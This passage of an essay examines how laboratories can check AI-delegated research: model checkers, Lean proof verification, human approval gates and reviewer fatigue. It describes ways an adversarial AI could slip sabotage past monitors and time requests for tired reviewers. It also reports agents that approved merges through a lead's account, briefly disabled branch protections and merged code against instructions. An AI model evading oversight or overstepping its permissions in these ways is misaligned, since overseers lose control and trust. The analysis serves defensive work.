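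In the citation tests, models caught nearly all the citations to the wrong case. They did much worse on a subtler fault, a citation to the right case but the wrong page, because they often accepted a passage on the same topic as support. A trusted model could make the same mistake with a research report that cites a real log file for a number the file doesn't contain. With stronger prompts, the models in the citation tests caught more faults but also raised more false alarms.

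Fewer measurements cover whole experiments. AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its own model tests, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and checked it against cases that people had found. AISI treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss cases.

### Judges that err like the author

A checker may also go easy on an author whose mistakes it shares. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a score for how similar two models' mistakes are. If c is how often the models agree and e is how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy, the score is

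(c − e) / (1 − e).

For example, two models that are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 68% of them if their errors were independent. If they agree on 84% instead, the score is 0.5. The full version also uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

In one study, nine models judged the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, and part of this correlation remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of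 the test that had an answer key, scoring 51% against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

These judges relied only on their own knowledge, so a checker with access to raw data and logs may be less biased. The models are also old. But the effect of similarity was larger for the smaller judges, which is a concern for a method that usually relies on a weaker model.

Goel and colleagues also compared about 130 models and found that their mistakes become more alike as they become more capable. Other evidence on how far models' errors overlap is mixed. If the trend continues, a laboratory that upgrades both its author and its checker could get a checker that is better overall but less useful for catching the new author's mistakes.

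The laboratory also has to weigh how far it can trust a checker against how similar the checker is to the model that did the work. It has the best grounds for trusting its own models because it knows most about their training, but they are likely to resemble the model being checked. Another company's model may make different mistakes, but the laboratory can't inspect its training.

### An author that can predict the checker

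The 80% catch rate is an average over faults that were not chosen to evade the checker. An honest agent's mistakes are of this kind, so the laboratory can expect the checker to catch about 80% of them. An adversarial AI gains nothing from a fault that the checker catches. If it can predict the checker's verdicts perfectly, it will choose every fault from the 20% that the checker misses. The checker will still raise about 50 flags, but all of them will be false.

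Even imperfect predictions help the author get faults past the checker. Suppose the author correctly predicts the verdict for 90% of the faults the checker would miss and 90% of those it would catch. If the author then uses only the faults it predicts the checker will miss, the checker catches 31% of them, so people see about three of the 10 sabotaged outputs instead of eight. The author is the stronger model, so it may well be able to predict what is difficult for a weaker one.

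A laboratory that tests its checker only on random errors, or on past incidents as OpenAI did when it replayed the July runs, will overestimate how well the checker works. It should also test the checker on faults that skilled people or other strong models designed to get past it. Developers' assessments of their own monitoring deserve similar caution. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged from unpublished examples that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

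People can also read a random sample of the outputs that the checker passed. Suppose all 10 sabotaged outputs got past the checker. If people read a random 5% of the unflagged outputs and recognize sabotage when they see it, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the 10, whichever kinds of sabotage the checker tends to miss.

Diffuse sabotage may never reach the threshold. Suppose sound study designs get an average suspicion score of 20, with a standard deviation of 15, and deliberately weakened ones average 23. A single score of 23 would attract no attention. But the average of 200 such scores has a standard error of only 1.1 points, so a 3-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance. The laboratory should therefore keep all the scores and compare the averages for different agents on similar work. This can work only if the weakness raises the trusted model's scores at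 least slightly, and if the laboratory has sound designs for comparison.

### Tests, type checkers and proof checkers

Software developers have long relied on mechanical verifiers. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. A type checker analyzes a program without running it and rejects it if the code mixes up kinds of data, for instance by adding a number to a name. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

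Tests cover only the inputs someone thought of. An agent that can see the tests may also write a program that passes them and fails on other inputs. A type checker covers every run of the program, but usually only for simple properties. A proof can cover every run and almost any property people can state exactly, though writing one takes much more work.

Fixed rules can also avoid most false alarms. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a tool for checking scientific manuscripts. The tool's rules for broken citations and cross-references caught 67 of 68 planted errors, with no false alarms. If the false-alarm rate is zero, every flag is right, whatever the base rate. The tool did much worse where the rules depended on uncertain matches, such as searching a database for a reference by its title. When the researchers had a language model judge 379 of the tool's findings, it rated 60% of them false.

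A laboratory can combine the two kinds of check by requiring the trusted model to support each suspected fault with a test that a program can run. In Anthropic's bug test, a reported bug counted only if the model supplied an input that produced different results in the faulty and corrected versions of the software. A new grading script has no corrected version, but the trusted model could submit an answer that the script might mark wrongly. If the script labels a blank answer "honest", for example, a person can confirm the fault in seconds.

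### The Lean check of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis says that the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at complex numbers with real part 1/2. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof he had found with Claude's help. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that the proof is about 17 million lines of code, far too long for anyone to read.

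The code is in Lean, a programming language in which people can state and prove theorems. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every step of the proof. As long as the kernel works and the theorem is stated correctly, nobody has to trust the author or know how it found the proof.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four criteria.

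1. **The formal statement is correct.** It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof, so the author of the proof didn't get to choose what it had to prove.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file.
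3. **The code proves that statement.** Members of the community put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem in the proof.
4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers, some of them in different programming languages.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Sutherland records further precautions. The compiled Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte, so nobody had changed a definition. The proof used only the three standard axioms, so it didn't assume what it was supposed to prove. One checker, con-leche, went through the whole exported proof in just over three minutes.

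Claude also ran Sutherland's checks, and it had written con-leche under close human supervision. This would have been a serious weakness if the check had been one model's opinion of another's work, but other people repeated the work with their own machines and tools, and a human programmer had written nanoda, one of the other checkers.

A proof checker can have bugs too. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, that its author produced with AI assistance and that appeared in July 2026. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of the checker nanoda both accepted it, because of two unrelated bugs. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the kernel bug, and nanoda's bug was already fixed in its latest version.

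Since then, Lean has added four more kernels to its standard release, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. One is con-leche, which comes with a proof that its checking method is consistent, assuming that set theory is. Another is a translation of con-leche into Rust, in case the first version's compiler has a bug. A false proof would now have to get past several different programs. This is a much better use of redundancy than asking several language models for their opinions, because the programs' rules leave no room for judgment.

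A kernel cannot check whether a statement means what people think it means. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c if n is at least 3. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A true statement that differs from the intended one is more dangerous, because a valid proof of it will pass every check.

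When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily assume it did. Checking the statement can also be hard. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which another AI system has proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena Project's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

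### What a machine can check in the filter experiment

The report on the filter has a similar problem. Any verifier would correctly confirm that "the script marked 20 of the 500 answers as deceptive", even if the model left 333 of the answers blank. But mechanical checks can settle many of the smaller claims behind the 4% figure.

| Claim | Mechanical check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The filter follows its written rule | Recompute the list of dropped documents | Whether those documents cause deception |
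| The script handles blank answers | Run it on some, and require a separate "no answer" mark | Whether the other marks are right |
| The report covers every prompt | Check that all the marks add up to 500 | Whether the prompts resemble ordinary use |
| The two models differ only in the filter | Compare the records of code, settings and data | Whether one training run was lucky |
| The rate fell from 12% to 4% | Recount the marks and redo the arithmetic | Whether the filter caused the drop |

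A type checker can enforce the separate mark for blank answers. If the script has to return "honest", "deceptive" or "no answer", a strict type checker will reject any later program that doesn't handle "no answer". A developer could also prove that the three counts always add up to the number of prompts. Neither check can establish that an answer is deceptive, because nobody has an exact definition of deception that a program could apply. In *Cyber Defence*, Metz describes the same limit in ordinary software, where someone first has to specify how a program should behave, and the program may still behave in ways its designers didn't foresee.

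These checks take little effort and would catch the blank answers if they were an honest error. An adversarial AI would instead hide its flaw in something listed in the last column, such as wrong marks on evasive answers. The laboratory should therefore use the trusted model and the available reading time to check the answers themselves.

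## Human approval before steps that cannot be undone

Mechanical checks can show whether the marks add up, but someone still has to decide whether to use the filter in the production run. A review gate stops work until someone approves the next step. Gates matter most before steps that no rollback or compensation can reverse.

### Where gates belong

A laboratory should require human approval for only a few steps, because people stop reading requests that come too often. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some of those rejections are surely a matter of taste, but they suggest that people still think when a request involves a real decision. Of 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins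 at key milestones.

Six kinds of step seem important enough for a gate.

| Step | Why it needs a gate | What the reviewer should see |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing data or model weights | Outsiders keep their copies | The exact files, who will get them, and a search for confidential material |
| Spending | The money or computing time is gone | The price, and the total spent so far |
| Issuing new credentials | The agent can do more from then on | Everything the credential permits, and when it expires |
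| Merging into shared code | Other people build on the change | The changed lines, and the results of the tests |
| Publishing | Readers may act on the claim | The raw results, and the replicator's report |
| Using a finding in production | A later reversal is slow and incomplete | The raw results, every failed run, the replicator's report, and a plan for going back |

The spending limit should apply to the running total. If only orders above $10,000 need approval, an agent can place twenty orders of $9,000 without asking anyone. The approval step for credentials has to show what a token permits, since the token used to delete PocketOS's database allowed much more than the company knew.

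Version control can undo a merge, so most merges don't need a person's full attention. The exceptions are changes that a later irreversible step will rely on, such as the filter's grading script. Similarly, one engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the agent write all his code without asking permission, but when it reviews other people's changes on his behalf, he checks each review himself.

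### What the reviewer should see

Before deciding whether to approve the production run, the research lead could read the agent's report, which gives the 4% figure and a reasonable explanation of it, or open ten answers picked at random from the filtered model's 500. If 333 of the 500 are blank, the ten will almost certainly include several blanks, and reading them takes about five minutes. The lead should also see any changes to the grading script since a person last checked it and, if the agent tried forty filters, the scores of all forty. The second team should send the replicator's report directly to the lead, without the first team's comments.

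*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that people tend to accept detailed, authoritative-looking descriptions of a change without checking them. Anthropic's automatic permission check reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's prose, because an agent can argue persuasively that a dangerous action is safe (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*). When the developers added the agent's prose and the output of its tools, the check was worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. People may be just as easy to persuade. The agent's summary is still useful as a list of claims to check, but the reviewer shouldn't begin with it.

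Comments from a trusted model can also mislead reviewers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The reviews changed which parts of the code the developers focused on. The developers found more minor faults but no more serious ones, and they didn't save time. Reviewers may do better if they write down their own concerns before reading the model's.

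### Default refusal, expiry and two approvers

An approval step needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers. Under default refusal, a missing answer counts as a refusal. The evaluation at OpenAI in June 2026 continued under the opposite rule. When Claude Code's automatic check blocks an agent three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, the agent must stop and ask a person, and the run ends if nobody is available. This limit also keeps an agent from trying variations of a refused action until one gets through.

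Refusing by default slows down good work. If the only person who can approve a training run is asleep, the processors may sit idle for eight hours. The laboratory can name a deputy, or have the agents prepare other work in the meantime. It should be reluctant to shorten the review itself, because the damage from a mistake, unlike the loss from a delay, may be unknown.

Approvals should expire after a set time, and immediately if anything they cover changes. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes approvals at Bashi AI, a London startup where agents helped produce most of the code. Developers there propose each change as a pull request, and the hosting service GitHub records who approved which version. In less than three weeks, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests because someone had altered the code after it was approved. One engineer also approved two changes on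 the condition that a certain fix was made, but GitHub counted these as ordinary approvals, and both changes went into the shared code without the fix. A reviewer who has a condition should refuse approval until it is met.

Two-person approval requires a second person to agree before a step goes ahead. Bashi AI required approval from someone other than a change's author, and from October 3, 2026, all 263 merges into its main code, excluding those by an automatic updating program, satisfied the rule. But in 71 of them, an agent had submitted the only approval through the account of Manji, the technical lead. Manji had made some of these decisions himself and left others to agents. There is no record of which were which, so the approvals alone can't establish whether a person looked at a given change.

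The agents could also change the approval settings. Before October, one script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a change, and restored the setting ten seconds later. Agents made every change to the protection settings that Manji found in their transcripts. They didn't reliably follow written instructions, either. An agent that had been told only to research and report merged two pull requests, and the team found out by chance.

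This is one company's report on itself, but the remedy is clear enough. Agents need their own accounts, which can propose changes but whose approvals don't count. Only people should hold the credentials that approve a step or change the rules, and no agent should be able to use them.

### Reviewing everything or a sample

If agents propose 40 changes a day and a careful review takes 30 minutes, reviewing them all takes 20 hours a day, or two and a half people working full time. The number of changes is likely to grow faster than the staff. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output rose from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting agents. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) estimates that 10,000 agents would write about ten thousand times more text than 1,000 full-time researchers could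 read. Many projects already leave much of the reviewing to agents. In the repositories studied for *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), agents were the only reviewers of 58% of the agent-written pull requests that had a recorded review, while people were the only reviewers of 8%.

People can instead read a random sample of the changes. Suppose they read 10% and recognize any bad change they see. If there is only one bad change, they have a 10% chance of catching it. If there are 30, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%.

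As with replication, sampling is nearly useless against concentrated sabotage, so the laboratory has to review every step where one act could do serious harm. If three of the 40 daily changes lead to such a step, a person could spend an hour on each of those three and 30 minutes on each of four others picked at random. That would take five hours a day, compared with 20 hours to spend 30 minutes on every change.

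Sampling works much better against diffuse sabotage, but it takes time. If one change in a hundred is bad, agents make a bad change every two and a half days, and checking a 10% sample finds one every 25 days on average. By then, about nine others have gone through. Finding the first one could easily take twice as long, so snapshots should go back much further than 25 days. Once the laboratory has found one bad change, it should read everything else that the same model did.

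### How well people review

All these figures are based on the assumption that reviewers recognize a problem when they see one. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 36 people who used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

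In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond what the task required, so they were not simply careless. But many of their checks couldn't have revealed the defect. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't see what it meant. It could help to have reviewers at the gate write down what result would show that the change is wrong, and then look for it. For the filter's grading script, a reviewer might write "a blank answer marked honest".

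Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub in 2025. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. But the agents were also being updated, and the study had no direct measure of code quality, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved.

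Anthropic tested permission requests by having 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and, once in each session, replacing the text of a request with an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces manual approval, so an engineer protecting a real system might catch more than 13.6%. But the testers would have added little to the automatic check. They caught only six (5%) of the 116 commands it let through, which would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. People and the model seem to have found the same commands difficult. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems, where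 a reviewer can spend an hour on one request instead of a few seconds.

Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience reduced the effect, but a laboratory can't rely on it alone.

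Better agents could make this worse. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that the bias grows as automation becomes more accurate, and that training and reminders to verify have done little to reduce it. People also miss things more often when they are rare. In an experiment cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching a series of images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Sabotage would presumably appear in fewer than 1% of the steps that people review.

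These results change the sampling arithmetic a good deal.

| Share of bad changes that a reviewer recognizes | Chance of catching one bad change | Chance of catching at least one of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 96% |
| 39%, as for the silent defects | 4% | 70% |
| 13.6%, as for the dangerous commands | 1.4% | 34% |

### When more reviewers make things worse

Adding reviewers may not make approval safer. Officials wanted more guards for nuclear security after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but the political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards can increase the risk they are meant to reduce. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* sets out Sagan's three reasons and simulates them.

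Redundancy can make a system less safe in three ways. The first is social shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to do the job. With two approvers on the filter, each may assume that the other has read the answers. The second is that an added component can cause the whole system to fail, as when a fire in one engine destroys an aircraft or a guard works for the attackers. The third is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they feel safer. A team might submit a half-tested filter for approval because it expects two reviewers to find any problems.

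Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) reworks Sagan's numbers for shirking. In Sagan's model, a single guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn considers it more plausible that each extra guard lowers it by 15% of its current level. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming the guards fail independently.

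| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition takes off 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

In Sagan's version, the sixth guard makes the whole force useless, while in Bunn's, guards beyond the fourth add almost nothing but do little harm. Nobody had data to show which was more accurate, and research review may differ from both. But in both, the second guard helps, and most of the benefit comes from the first few. This is a reasonable argument for requiring two approvers at the most important gates, and against sending every request to a committee of six.

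More approvers also create more accounts that an agent might compromise. Suppose any one of ten people can approve a release, and each account has an independent 2% chance of being compromised. The chance that an agent can approve its own release is then 18%. If two of the ten have to approve, it falls to 1.6%. These figures don't apply if an agent can reach several accounts at once. Bunn, replying to Sagan, similarly points out that a larger force has enough people for a two-person rule. People who handle nuclear weapons routinely follow such a rule, and Russia's guards use a three-person rule.

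Dividing the review between two people discourages shirking, because neither can assume that someone else is doing their part. One reviewer could read the answers from the filter experiment while the other compares the training records, and each would sign only for their own part. But each part then has only one reader, so the laboratory loses the redundancy it wanted. Both reviewers should independently check the few facts that decide the matter, and record their verdicts before they talk to each other.

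The other reply to Sagan is to measure how well reviewers catch faults. Bunn recommends tests in which mock attackers try to break in, and airport luggage scanners sometimes insert a fake weapon into the image of a bag. Similarly, a laboratory can plant faults in the changes it sends for review and have a program withdraw each one after the reviewer decides. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted faults, their catch rate is about 40%, with a standard error of 7 percentage points. The laboratory can use that rate in the sampling calculation instead of assuming that reviewers catch everything.

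Planted faults can also make reviewers more alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a rare letter T among similar shapes. Adding images that always contained a T, and telling the students afterwards where it was, helped them find the Ts in the other images without noticeably increasing false alarms. When there were two possible targets, the benefit for each depended on how often the added images contained it. So planting only blank answers would teach reviewers to look for blank answers, and perhaps to overlook leaked test prompts.

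The evidence for planted cases is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested them against double reading, where two people look at every image, at equal workload. People who saw planted cases found more targets but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing sign that they had become better at telling targets from non-targets. At an approval gate, a false alarm takes an hour or two to investigate, so more false alarms may be acceptable there in exchange for catching more errors. They would be harder to justify for 40 routine changes a day.

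### A gate against an adversary

Unlike an honest agent, an adversarial AI might time its requests for when the reviewer is tired. It might also influence what the reviewer reads and how many requests arrive, so the approval process has to keep all three out of the AI's control.

A program that no agent can alter should assemble the material for review from the authoritative logs, and the reviewer or a random number generator should choose the sample. The review could still miss a careful adversary, which would avoid anything as visible as 333 blank answers. Suppose the adversary causes 20 evasive answers to be marked as honest, so that the reported rate of deceptive answers is 4% when the true rate is 8%. If the research lead reads ten random answers from the 480 marked honest, the chance of seeing at least one of the 20 is about 35%. Raising that chance to 95% would require reading about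 70 answers, which would take 35 minutes. The lead would also have to notice that the answer was marked wrongly, which would be difficult because the adversary chose answers that were open to argument.

The volume of requests is easier to control. If agents submit 80 changes a day instead of 40 and reviewers still have 20 hours, each change gets 15 minutes of review instead of 30. The laboratory should keep the time per review constant and let the queue grow. If requests are refused by default, a long queue delays work but doesn't let any change through unread. The laboratory can also limit how many requests each group of agents may submit per day, so that a group that sends many trivial requests delays only its own work.

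Anthropic's testers got worse at refusing dangerous commands as a session went on. Dissanayake and colleagues found a sharper effect, though in a very small sample. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects right after the agent had visibly failed at a task, but only one of 11 if the agent had completed a task correctly in between. An adversary could therefore behave well for weeks and submit its one harmful request late on a Friday. People should review irreversible steps at the start of the day, before any routine requests, and a request still unanswered at its deadline should not count as approved.

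With these rules, a gate can seriously hinder concentrated sabotage, because the harmful act needs approval from a person who has an hour to examine it and expects some requests to be bad. The gate does much less against diffuse sabotage. A reviewer who reads that a study used 200 prompts instead of 500 may understand the choice and still approve it, since many sound studies use 200. If reviewers object to only 5% of deliberately weakened designs, reviewing a 10% sample of 30 such designs has a 14% chance of producing any objection. Reviewing all 30 raises the chance to 79%, but the reviewer would probably just ask for more prompts, and the agent would agree and add them.

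## When research findings cannot be tested safely or taken back

A reviewer can reject a bad finding only if there is some way to tell it is bad. For some findings, the only full test is to act on them. If a laboratory concludes that its new model is safe to put in charge of research, it can't be sure until the model is in charge, and by then it may be too late to reverse the decision.

### Why a finding is harder to undo than a file

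A laboratory can undo a mistaken change to a file by restoring a saved copy, but correcting a mistaken finding doesn't reverse the plans that people based on it. Suppose a research lead reads a report that a filter cuts deceptive answers to 4%. Because the filter seems to work, the laboratory closes two other projects on deception and moves six people to other teams. If the finding proves wrong a year later, withdrawing the report can change the lead's mind about the number, but it won't recover the year of work that those projects lost.

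Publication spreads the problem to people the laboratory doesn't know. Other developers may build the filter into their own training, and the laboratory can't make them read a retraction or retrain their models. Releasing a model has similar effects, as with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

### The filter's effect on later research

Suppose the lead approves the filter, but the rate of deceptive answers fell from 12% to 4% only because some answers were blank. Users dislike blank answers, so later training teaches the production model to answer everything. Its rate of deceptive answers returns to 12%, while the laboratory still believes it is 4%.

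The laboratory then uses the model as a research agent. Because the model seems unusually honest, people read only 50 of the 1,000 reports it writes each month. If 12% of the reports contain a misleading statement and reviewers recognize 39% of these, the same share that participants fixed in the experiment on hidden code defects, the reviewers will find an average of 2.3 misleading reports among the 50. The laboratory expected two, or 4% of the sample, so the check appears to confirm the false figure. If the laboratory had measured its reviewers' detection rate with planted faults, it would have divided 2.3 by 0.39 and estimated that about six reports were misleading, or 12% of the sample.

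Meanwhile, the model writes honesty tests for its successor and recommends which safety projects to continue. If someone discovers the blank answers two years later, the laboratory can restore the documents the filter removed and trace the models derived from the faulty one. But it also has to reconsider two years of safety research, including the tests its newest model passed.

Anthropic has had a milder problem of this kind. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The error exposed about 8% of chains of thought (the models' written reasoning) to the reward function, which scores outputs during training. A model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good. According to Redwood Research, the error significantly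 reduces confidence that the reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave. Anthropic can correct the training code, but findings that rely on these models' written reasoning are now weaker evidence.

### Errors that survive review

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that delegated research could convince a laboratory that a dangerous model is safe even if no agent is scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. In the plan they examine, each generation of agents helps study the next. The result is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming.

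Bowkis and colleagues consider errors that nobody notices. The plan could also fail through sabotage, or because nobody finds a way to align the next model, but they set both possibilities aside. In the second case, the laboratory would at least know that it had failed.

Their argument starts from the difference between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear standard of success, while a fuzzy task has none, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as judging whether a picture contains a bus, which people can do without being able to say exactly how. The dangerous tasks are those on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

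Safety research has many of these because researchers can't measure alignment directly. It would be reckless to give a powerful model a real chance to cause a catastrophe and see whether it takes it, so researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge how much these reveal. In the filter example, counting the marks is crisp, but deciding whether 500 test prompts can predict how a model will behave while it runs a research program is fuzzy.

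Scientists have often misjudged questions on which they lacked good evidence. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light traveled through an invisible medium, the aether. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity eventually led physicists to abandon the idea. Physics recovers from such mistakes because later experiments reveal them with little harm. But people may first discover that a safety assessment is wrong when the disaster it was meant to prevent happens.

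People make these errors too, but training can make agents' errors harder to find. Suppose that agents' first 1,000 reports contain 100 serious errors, of which reviewers notice 80. Developers then train the agents on the reviewers' verdicts, which removes 95% of the errors that reviewers would notice and none of the others. The next 1,000 reports contain 24 serious errors, of which reviewers notice four. The research is much better, but the reviewers now catch 17% of the errors instead of 80%. Finding only four errors in 1,000 reports may also persuade them that little is wrong.

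Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model under test see what the test is for. Later research may rely on arguments that people can't follow. The damage grows if agents define the measures of success, because every project that optimizes a flawed measure inherits the flaw. For example, if an agent defined the deception rate so that blank answers count as honest, many later filters could score well only because they led to more blank answers.

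### Ten papers with one assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if each paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each offer evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If the papers are treated as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But all ten may assume the same theory of how models behave, such as the persona selection model, according to which a model's behavior is that of a character it learned during training. If that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten may fail.

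For example, suppose the laboratory starts with a 20% probability that the model is scheming, or odds of 1 to 4, and each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. Ten independent papers would divide the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and reduce the probability to 0.024%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case a scheming model would produce the same ten results as an honest one. The ten results are then about 0.101 times as likely from a scheming model as from an honest one, because

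0.9 × (1/1,024) + 0.1 ≈ 0.101.

Multiplying the starting odds by this factor gives a probability of about 2.5%, a hundred times the first estimate. A hundred papers with the same assumption would lower it only to 2.4%. Like extra checkers that are similar to each other, extra papers that share an assumption add almost no information, and the laboratory would learn more from one paper that tested the assumption.

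Shared assumptions can be hard to find. Agents share weights and training data, reviewers share biases, and papers borrow one another's methods. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can depend on one another even if no two of them do when considered alone. A laboratory could base its assessment on a few key papers instead, but if an agent chooses them, the laboratory has to trust that agent's judgment of what matters.

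The argument explains how a false assessment could arise, but not how likely one is. The agents' known errors are mostly easy to catch, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody can count the unknown ones.

### The case for delegating anyway

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, where he sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some work tries to improve a number, such as a model's score on a test. Most science relies on experiments and mathematics, which expose wrong ideas even when there is no single number to judge by. Experiments and mathematics don't help much with what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, so people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing.

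Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science. It has some advantages over biology, because researchers can inspect and alter a model freely and run experiments at the speed of a computer. He would delegate this work first and use it to improve the evaluation of the rest. For example, researchers could train a model on easy problems, see how well it does on harder ones that they can still check, and use the pattern to predict how well it will do on problems they can't check. Companies that want AI to do biology or engineering face similar problems in evaluating its work, so they have a reason to help solve them.

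Experiments still require conceptual judgment. One critic of the essay had found two estimates of how long a neurotransmitter, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, takes to be reabsorbed. One was about 1 millisecond and the other about 10. The critic argued that repeating the experiments would have produced the same two numbers, because one measurement rested on a wrong assumption about what it measured. Carlsmith replied that once an AI suggests such an explanation, people can probably test it. The critic answered that although people can check a flaw an AI points out, they can't check its assurance that nothing is missing.

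The best recent results support delegation where success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the paper on Anthropic's August study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) explain that they chose their ten problems partly because benchmarks fixed in advance determine whether a solution works. Even so, when the agents optimized against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

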